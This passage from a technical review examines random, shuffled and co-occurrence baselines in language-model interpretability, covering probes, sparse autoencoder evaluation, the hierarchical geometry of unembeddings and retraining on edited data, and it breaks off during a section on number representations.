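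Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe learns labels by how far it can compress them. Imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a few labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, and both retrain on everything sent so far. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the rule from few examples. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random control tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the control tags took 302, because the probe needed far more examples to learn the control tags.

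### Randomising every weight or only the layers

A finding can beat every shuffle even if the network has learned nothing. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared word similarities across image models, and shuffled the words among others of the same length. Every comparison, including those with an untrained model, beat all 1,000 shuffles. Words with similar letters look alike, which may be enough for an untrained model to pass. To find out what training contributes, researchers need an untrained network as a baseline.

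This baseline became prominent in research on images. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews a 2018 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision. Many methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised all the network's weights. An edge detector, which uses no network, often produced similar maps.

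Randomising every weight in a language model also randomises its token embeddings. The network then contains no learned information about words, but each token still has its own vector, so a probe can tell words apart. If "awful" appears in many negative reviews, the probe can learn from its training labels that the random vector for "awful" signals a negative review. Averaging such vectors over a review gives a scrambled form of its word counts. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) randomised all the weights of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and searched their activations for interpretable features. The random models scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained ones 0.76 to 0.84, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities among input embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much the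 scores vary between random networks.

The other option is to keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above them. Voita and Titov did this with ELMo on a second part-of-speech dataset:

| Representation | Accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings alone | 91.3% | 462 kilobits |
| Trained embeddings, random first layer | 95.7% | 294 kilobits |
| Fully trained model, first layer | 97.8% | 192 kilobits |

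Random layers recovered more than half of the trained layers' improvement over the embeddings. Even without training, they mix in information from neighbouring words, which helps a probe decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang found an even smaller gap between untrained and trained layers on their data. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

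Randomising all the weights tests whether training produced the structure, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the layers add. Neither baseline removes word associations from the trained network's layers, so co-occurrence could still explain why a probe does better on the trained network than on a random one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists less drastic nulls, such as randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained model, or rotating the activations at random. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, because it mixes their activations together, but it would be useless for a ridge probe, which would learn correspondingly rotated weights and make exactly the same predictions.

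### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

That paper opens with a deliberately careless analysis. It runs 300 film reviews through a BERT with random weights and correlates many components of the activations with whether each review was positive. Several correlations have p-values below 0.05. About ten of 200 unrelated components would pass that threshold by chance, so a standard correction for multiple tests removes the problem. The correction doesn't help when a random network truly does better than guessing, which the paper's appendix tests for in three experiments, each with 100 random networks.

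| Property | Trained model | Items | Weights randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 1,000 sentences | All |
| Part of speech | BERT | 500 sentences | All |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160m | Gurnee and Tegmark's world places | All except the embeddings |

For sentiment, the probes used the average activation over each sentence. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. Most of what looked like a representation of sentiment could therefore have come from the probe learning which words are positive. A larger test might still detect a benefit from BERT's training, because the sample was small and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

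For parts of speech, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers beat the random networks significantly. Their advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the tokens themselves and survives random layers. Because the embeddings were random too, the probes on the random networks presumably memorised each word's usual tag, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

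Memorising words works less well for places because many names in the test set contain words that the probe has never seen, so the trained embeddings matter here. Pythia's embeddings alone, averaged over the tokens of each name, gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. Random layers helped with parts of speech because neighbouring words are informative, but a place name has no surrounding sentence, and the random mixing seems only to blur what the embeddings contain.

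The trained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The paper concludes that Pythia "eventually learns to encode space explicitly" beyond what its embeddings contain. But 25 standard deviations can be a small difference in R² if the random networks all score about the same. If the standard deviation were 0.004, for example, the difference would be 0.10. The random layers are also a lower baseline than the embeddings, which score 0.45. In this example, a final layer that scored 0.48 would beat the random networks by 0.10 but the embeddings by only 0.03.

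The layers clearly contribute more in larger models. In Barenholtz's tests of Pythia-2.8B, averaged input embeddings gave an R² of 0.52 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, and the best layer gave 0.76 and 0.79. That improvement must come from training, but the model could have learned either a map or only richer word associations, such as which names go with "fjord" and which with "dengue". In both cases it would beat a network with random layers.

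## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into thousands of features without using labels, and another language model then describes what each feature seems to mean. Plausible descriptions are easy to find after the fact, so SAE features need a random baseline at least as much as probes, which test for a property the researcher chose in advance. On the usual automatic scores, features from untrained networks often do about as well as features from trained ones. Measures of how many different tokens activate a feature, or of how well it matches a property chosen in advance, distinguish the two much better.

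### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single entry of an activation rarely has one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

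An SAE tries to recover those directions. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third alone. Training favours the second description because it uses fewer features. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e) and â = W_d f + b_d,

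where a is the activation, f lists the strength of every feature, and â is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder W_e determines when a feature fires, and the columns of the decoder W_d are the directions. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the total strength. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. Bricken and colleagues split the activations of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

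### How the descriptions are scored

Nobody can read through that many features, so researchers show a language model the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a short description. They then test the description with "fuzzing", in which the language model sees excerpts with some tokens marked. Using only the description, it has to tell excerpts where the feature fires on the marked tokens from excerpts where it doesn't, and the score is the AUC. In a related test, "detection", the model judges which whole excerpts activate the feature.

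A high score means that the description predicts when the feature fires. It doesn't mean that the network computes anything complicated, since a feature that fires only on the word "papers" is among the easiest to describe.

An early LessWrong post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared autointerpretation scores for learned dictionaries with scores for random directions and single neurons. These baselines replace the dictionary but still use the trained network, so they cannot measure how much the network's training contributes to the scores.

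### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained a new SAE for each version of each model, at several layers. Every SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has entries, with 32 active at a time. They scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing results were:

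| Version | Token embeddings | Layers | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Randomised throughout | Random, one per token | Random | Similar to trained |
| Before training | Random, one per token | Initial weights | Similar to trained |
| Noise control | New noise at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance |

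The two randomised versions draw each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained one. This keeps the overall scale of the weights, which can differ greatly between a trained model and its initial state. SAE reconstruction scores were also closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the noise control. The results held when Heap and colleagues varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs, and when they trained some on ten times as much text. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

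The noise control has trained layers, but a token gets a different vector each time it appears. The fully randomised network has no trained weights, but each token keeps the same vector. Since the randomised network scores well and the noise control doesn't, a good score seems to depend mainly on whether the activations consistently reflect the current input token.

One feature from the random networks fires on the token "lat", whether in "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname "Dovlatov". Another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the second feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds abstract but misses the pattern.

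### Why random networks have sparse features

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, a = Dz + noise, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wa = (WD)z + W × noise.

The directions change from D to WD, but the list z of active features stays the same. In the example above, a matrix that swaps the two entries turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), which is 5 times (0.8, 0.6), so one feature is still enough.

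The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 sparse features compressed into 256 dimensions and compared it with normally distributed noise. SAEs needed far less feature activity to reconstruct the artificial data than to reconstruct the noise equally well. After both passed through a small untrained network, the difference was much smaller. GloVe vectors and matching noise also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations but left open which matters more in language models.

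### Token entropy

To find a measure that separates the networks, Heap and colleagues looked at how many different tokens activate each feature. If π(v) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token v, the feature's token entropy is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v).

With natural logarithms, a feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. If 90% of its activation is on "Stark" and 10% on one other token, the entropy is 0.33. If its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is log 8, or 2.08.

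In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction.

Combining entropy with fuzzing score is more informative. In random versions of the largest model, features that fired on more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model also had features that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

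Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary and don't treat it as a direct measure of abstraction. The analysis can miss features that depend on context. For example, a feature that fires on "May" only when it means the month would have an entropy of 0, even though the network has to use the surrounding words to compute that feature.

### Holding parts of the autoencoder random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model to test how much the SAE's own training contributes. They began with artificial data with known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and each SAE had the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK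 recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of which were the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

For real activations there is no list of true features, so they built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
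- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each feature fires stay random, and only the thresholds and directions are learned.

The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. The two fully frozen baselines use the starting distribution that Korznikov and colleagues chose for their main results.

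| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, best feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, best five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing here means predicting a property such as sentiment or profession from one or five features, where chance is 0.5. In the editing test, researchers replace the values of some features at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

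Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three sets of activations, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing.

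The editing score is also hard to interpret. An edit that changed nothing would leave all the other facts intact, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On Gemma's layer 12, where the test distinguishes between SAEs, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than the score expected from an edit that changes nothing.

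The soft-frozen decoder matched full training on editing, but it is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a different, useful direction learned in training, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a new direction. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the performance doesn't require the directions to move far.

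For descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. However, a description says when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is trained. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a fairer null for descriptions. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, so features that fire according to random weights can have good descriptions, though many don't.

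### Where trained networks clearly win

Two earlier studies found large differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues report that description scores clearly separated trained from random versions of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap is wider in small models. The type of activation may also matter. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside a layer, while Heap and colleagues used the running total to which each layer adds its output, which still includes the original token embedding.

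The second study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used board games. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from 16 million games written only as lists of moves. They defined 768 properties in advance, one for each type of piece on each square, such as a knight on f3. They then found the feature that best detected each property and averaged the accuracy of these features. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs on the trained network recovered considerably more of the game's structure than SAEs on a random one.

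Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because rare words often correspond to distinct meanings, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. The tests also differ. In the fuzzing test, a description can be anything that fits the feature, including a single token. The chess properties are fixed beforehand, and the list of moves never states them directly. A feature tied to the current token cannot detect a knight on f3, because that depends on where the knight went and whether the opponent has since captured it.

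### Measures designed to pass these checks

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, also fixed the properties in advance, but for image models. They matched features to attributes that people had labelled in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. They then changed one attribute at a time in the images and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. The score on this editing test fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. A common measure of whether each feature responds to similar images barely changed, and another standard measure was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. These checks randomise the SAE or its input, so they don't show what training the image model contributes.

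In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still had high detection scores. Stable features aren't necessarily abstract, since some fire on a single word. Unstable features together span similar directions in every run, so they aren't pure noise, but each SAE divides that space differently.

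Better tests may also widen the gap between trained and frozen SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, and recommended dropping two. With some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. On artificial data, probing with a few features tracked how well SAEs had recovered the true features. But on a single SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the usual five-dataset version of one-feature probing could not reliably detect differences below 0.035 from single runs. The best frozen baseline on that layer scored 0.029 below full training. A version with 113 datasets can detect differences of 0.004, so repeating the comparison with it would show more clearly whether frozen and fully trained SAEs perform equally well.

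### What a score says about one feature

An average can hide large differences between individual features. In *The Signs Were Always There*, which examined single entries of activations instead of SAE features, random networks scored above chance on average. But of the 175 concepts searched for in each random network, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in two networks, and 11 did in the third. A separate search without predefined concepts found one candidate in 600 attempts, and that candidate grouped "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo" with other unrelated tokens.

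To judge whether training produced a feature, researchers can compare how often similar features appear in trained and random networks. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of features in a trained network and 75% in a random one have a description score above 0.8. A high score is then only 1.07 times as common in the trained network, so it is almost no evidence that training produced the feature. If 20% of the trained network's features combine a high score with high entropy, compared with 1% of the random network's, that combination is 20 times as common and much better evidence. They could calculate the real percentages by running the same SAE and scoring procedure on both networks.

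Even a ratio of 20 would not rule out word associations as the explanation, because a random network has not learned any. A feature that fires on "Oslo", "Bergen" and "fjord" has fairly high entropy, is easy to describe and might well reappear in every SAE, but those words also have similar static vectors. Testing whether word associations explain such features would require training an SAE on static vectors and scoring its features the same way. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on GloVe vectors but measured only sparsity and reconstruction.

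## Category and hierarchy geometry under three controls

Researchers have tested a finding about how language models arrange categories using three controls: first random word lists, then shuffled vectors, and finally a model of word co-occurrence. Some parts of the finding hold for almost any list of words. Other parts depend on what the words mean, but co-occurrence statistics may be enough to produce most of those.

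### The claim

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the output vectors of language models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, also called an unembedding. The model scores a token as the possible next word by taking the dot product of the token's output vector and the final activation. Their main model, Google's Gemma 2B, has about 256,000 output vectors with 2,048 entries each.

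They first whitened these vectors, which means centring them and rescaling them so that they spread equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here γ(y) is the output vector of token y, E[γ] is the average output vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. Suppose centred output vectors have two uncorrelated entries with standard deviations 10 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) then point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Whitening divides the first entry by 10, which gives the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1).

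Park and colleagues also assigned each concept a vector. For "animal", they collected the words for animals and looked for a direction along which those words have a high average and little spread. They scaled the vector so that these words score 1 on average, while unrelated words should score about 0.

Their main prediction comes from what such a vector should do. Adding the "animal" vector to an activation should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour "owl" over "dog". Adding a vector v changes the log-odds of word y₁ over word y₀ by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), so all animal words must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues proved that if concept vectors meet such conditions exactly, the "animal" vector is orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "animal". For example, the vectors could be

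animal (2, 0, 0), bird (2, 1, 0), mammal (2, 0, 1).

"Bird" minus "animal" is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with "animal" is 0. "Bird" and "mammal" share the animal part, so their cosine similarity is 0.8.

The other claim is that the members of a natural category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. In a plot of Gemma's vectors, words for mammals, birds and fish clustered near the three corners of a triangle.

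To test the hierarchy claim at scale, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that organises English words by "is a" relations. They extracted 593 noun concepts with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. The cosine similarity between a parent concept's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy. They found the same for 364 verb concepts, and for nouns in Llama-3-8B.

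### Random words form the same shapes

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same analysis where no such structure should exist. They made up five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, and these also formed simplices and showed the predicted orthogonality. They got the same result for the animal categories after replacing Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

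This is correct for simplices. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. More generally, k points form a simplex unless they fit into a space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions, and a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will practically never fit into one.

The clusters at the corners are tidy partly because the plotted words are the same ones used to compute the category vectors. Suppose a nonsense category has 100 words with random vectors, and its category vector is their average. Each of the 100 words then scores 1 on that vector, give or take about 0.2, because it is part of the average. All other words score 0, give or take about 0.2. The plot would show a clear category even though the words have nothing in common.

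Orthogonality is also automatic if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Leaving centring aside, whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal to each other, with equal lengths. Take an invented parent category of "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond", with a subcategory of "dog" and "sandwich". If each word has its own axis, the averages are

parent (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), child (½, ½, 0, 0).

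Child minus parent is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the parent is 0. The same is true for any subcategory, because a parent with N words has a dot product of 1/N both with itself and with the average of any subset of those words.

Gemma has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 (1/√2048), so the result still holds approximately for made-up categories.

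Golechha and colleagues also reported that words for joy and sadness were orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This part of the challenge is weaker. Park's team replied that the plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When they estimated both vectors from the same word lists, the cosine similarity between sadness and joy was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. Sadness was also far from orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy, with a cosine similarity of 0.68. The hierarchy claim predicts a modest positive similarity between two concepts that share the parent "emotion".

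### Shuffling the words and splitting the data

Park and colleagues added several baselines in a revised version of their paper. In one, they replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine similarity moved far from 0. They took this to mean that the orthogonality isn't merely a by-product of high dimensions.

The baseline does rule out the simplest version of the objection, that everything is orthogonal to everything else. If the parent is (1, 0) and an unrelated child is (0, 1), child minus parent is (−1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the parent. The similarity is 0 only if the child's vector contains the parent's vector. But the invented categories above also meet that condition, because every word in the subcategory is also in the parent category.

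A second baseline tested this by shuffling the output vectors among the words. After the shuffle, the vectors for "mammal" were a random set, but still a subset of the vectors for "animal". The parent vector remained orthogonal to the difference between the child and parent vectors. Park and colleagues acknowledged that set inclusion could therefore explain their result, and derived the reason in an appendix.

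To remove this artefact, they estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine similarity then dropped to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with Gemma's real vectors.

The −0.2 is about what the calculation for orthogonal word vectors gives. The parent's vector is now an average of 0.7N words, so its dot product with itself rises to 1/(0.7N). Its dot product with the child is still 1/N on average, because the parent's sample includes only 70% of the words in the child's sample. The difference, 1/N − 1/(0.7N), is negative, and for a child with a third of the parent's words, the expected cosine similarity is −0.19.

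Real vectors avoid this drop because those in the same category share a component. Whichever animal words end up in the two samples, both averages contain the animal component, and differences between individual words matter much less. The surviving result is therefore good evidence that words in a WordNet category have similar output vectors.

This result is weaker evidence for a special rule about hierarchies. If subcategories divide up all the words in a category, the category's average is the average of theirs, weighted by size. Their weighted differences from the parent then sum to zero, so the dot products of those differences with the parent can't all be positive or all be negative. This is true of any vectors, at least when concept vectors are simple averages, which Park and colleagues describe as similar to their own estimates. The individual dot products are also small, which is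 informative because the averaging doesn't guarantee it.

Two other comparisons show more directly what word meanings contribute. Park and colleagues set aside 30% of each concept's words and scored them on a vector estimated from the rest. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also scored close to 0, as expected if a word scores high only because it helped determine the vector. In the second comparison, sibling concepts such as "bird" and "mammal" had similar vectors in Gemma and almost orthogonal ones after shuffling.

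All of these results concern whitened output vectors. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the parent vector was no longer orthogonal to the child-minus-parent difference. Their whitening method applies only to the final layer, and they leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open problem.

### A tree from word counts

The surviving structure is stronger than a shuffled baseline would produce, but word associations alone can also produce such structure, as they did for places. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart asked what geometry to expect if co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two words are in the WordNet hierarchy. Siblings such as "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, via "animal". The approach is the same as for months and years, but with distance measured on a tree instead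 of in time.

A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose M*, the bounded relative of PMI, is 2 for a word with itself, 1 for siblings and 0.5 for words on different branches:

| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fish | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flower | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 4 and doesn't distinguish the words. Next comes (1, 1, −1, −1) with eigenvalue 2, which separates animals from plants. The last two are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both with eigenvalue 1, and they separate bird from fish and flower from tree. After centring, the word vectors are

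bird (0.71, 0.71, 0), fish (0.71, −0.71, 0), flower (−0.71, 0, 0.71), tree (−0.71, 0, −0.71).

If we represent "animal" as the average of "bird" and "fish", its vector is (0.71, 0, 0). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" gives (0, 0.71, 0), which is orthogonal to the "animal" vector.

Nava and Wyart proved the general result for regular trees in which words for broader categories, such as "animal", also have positions. If M* is positive and falls with distance, the strongest component has the same sign for every word. Among the components that split the tree, the leading ones for larger branches have eigenvalues at least as high as those for smaller branches. A plot of the strongest components therefore shows the broad divisions first.

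In English Wikipedia, average M* fell with distance, roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. This gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart. For a 15-word binary tree, the formula gives eigenvalues of about 3.4 for the split between the two main branches, 2.7 for the splits one level down and 1.8 for those between the final pairs. The formula describes averages over thousands of pairs at each distance, and individual pairs can deviate from it considerably.

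### Tests on sampled trees

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled such 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting concepts, including "organism" and "cognition". They used only words that have one clear meaning and are single tokens in Gemma. They measured how far the k strongest components in the data span the same space as the k strongest in the theory. They compared spaces rather than individual components because splits at the same level can have equal eigenvalues, which lets their components mix. The score is 1 for a perfect match and averages k/15 by chance.

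The comparison used two sets of vectors. The first, labeled word2vec in the paper, consists of the leading eigenvectors of M*, computed from the Wikipedia counts, and tests whether real counts are regular enough for the theory. The second consists of Gemma 2B's output vectors and tests whether the pattern extends to a language model. Both sets matched the theory considerably better than vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary. They also matched it better than the same 15 vectors shuffled within each tree. This stricter shuffle, like the one within countries in the section on probes, rules out an explanation based only on which words are in the tree.

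The result also appeared with a different decay formula and with seven-word trees. The seven-word trees allowed 144 starting concepts, most of which beat the stricter shuffle. The result also held for output vectors that were centred but not whitened, where the orthogonality reported by Park and colleagues does not hold. The order of the splits is therefore a more robust sign of hierarchy than orthogonality.

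Nava and Wyart then repeated the orthogonality test with independent 70% samples, both on Gemma and on vectors generated from the fitted decay formula. In both cases the cosine similarities clustered near 0, but they were not exactly 0 even for the generated vectors, which contain no noise. In the generated vectors, held-out words also scored higher on their own category than random words did, with more spread than in Gemma.

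A model based purely on co-occurrence can thus pass the control that shuffled vectors fail. But the generated vectors come from WordNet distances, so the hierarchy is built into them. They show that the orthogonality follows if co-occurrence depends on distance in the tree, but not that actual Wikipedia counts, with their irregularities, would produce it as cleanly as Gemma does. Running the same test on ordinary GloVe or word2vec vectors would answer that question.

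### Triviality, text statistics and what is still open

The three controls divide the original finding as follows:

| Observation | Random or shuffled vectors | Vectors based on co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Categories form simplices | Same result | Automatic for almost any vectors |
| Parent is orthogonal to child minus parent, using all words | Same result | Near 0 in the four-word example |
| The same, using independent 70% samples | About −0.2 | Near 0 |
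| Held-out words score high on their category | Near 0 | Yes, with more spread than in Gemma |
| Broad branches separate before fine ones | Weak match | Predicted, and found in Wikipedia counts |

The simplices and the first orthogonality result are geometrically trivial. The last three observations depend on word meanings, but the tree-like decay of co-occurrence explains their general form.

We don't yet know whether the model uses this geometry in the way that motivated the theory. Park and colleagues reported that adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.22. However, they added the direction after the last layer, where its effect on the log-odds of two words is its dot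 product with the difference between their output vectors, whatever the text. These results therefore follow from the geometry and don't test whether the model's layers use the hierarchy.

The evidence from earlier layers is limited. Nava and Wyart took activations from the middle layer of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using single words such as "Animal" as the whole prompt. The activations matched the theory much less closely than the output vectors did, but still more closely than both shuffles. They didn't test other layers or words in sentences, where the hierarchy might be stronger. Their analysis also excludes ambiguous words, for which a model might build a hierarchy from context.

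Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful for a model's function "but is not driven by it". Their results support a weaker conclusion, that co-occurrence is enough to explain most of what researchers have measured in the output vectors. To find out whether co-occurrence actually causes this organisation in a language model, researchers would have to edit the training text and retrain the model.

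## Editing the training data and retraining

Retraining a language model on edited text tests whether co-occurrence actually produced a structure, not only whether it could have. In one experiment, language models stopped encoding a number's last digit when researchers replaced the numbers in the training text with random ones. Narrow edits are harder to interpret because the rest of the vocabulary can still carry the deleted information.

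### What an edit should leave alone

Suppose a probe correctly places Bergen in the north, and we suspect this is because "Bergen" often appears near "fjord". We could delete every sentence that contains both words, retrain the model and see whether the probe still works. But the deletion also makes "Bergen" rarer, and models learn less about rare words. If the probe did worse, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the lost association or the lower frequency. A better edit would replace each deleted sentence with two others, one containing "Bergen" without "fjord" and one containing "fjord" without "Bergen", so that both words stay about as common.

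The new model should differ from the old one only in its training text. Researchers therefore try to give both models the same random starting weights and present the data in the same order. They also need a control, such as a model trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen sentences, because removing any text can change the score.

### Four edits to the numbers in a corpus

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited training data to find out where language models' representations of numbers come from. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their tokenizer gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, and therefore its own embedding. They trained a linear probe to predict a number's last digit from its embedding.

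Random guessing gets the last digit right 10% of the time, but it gets the answer to "odd or even?" right 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa puts such tasks on one scale:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

Guessing gives a κ of 0, and a perfect probe gives a κ of 1, or 100%. On the unedited text, the probe had a κ of 85.4%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%, since (0.869 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.854.

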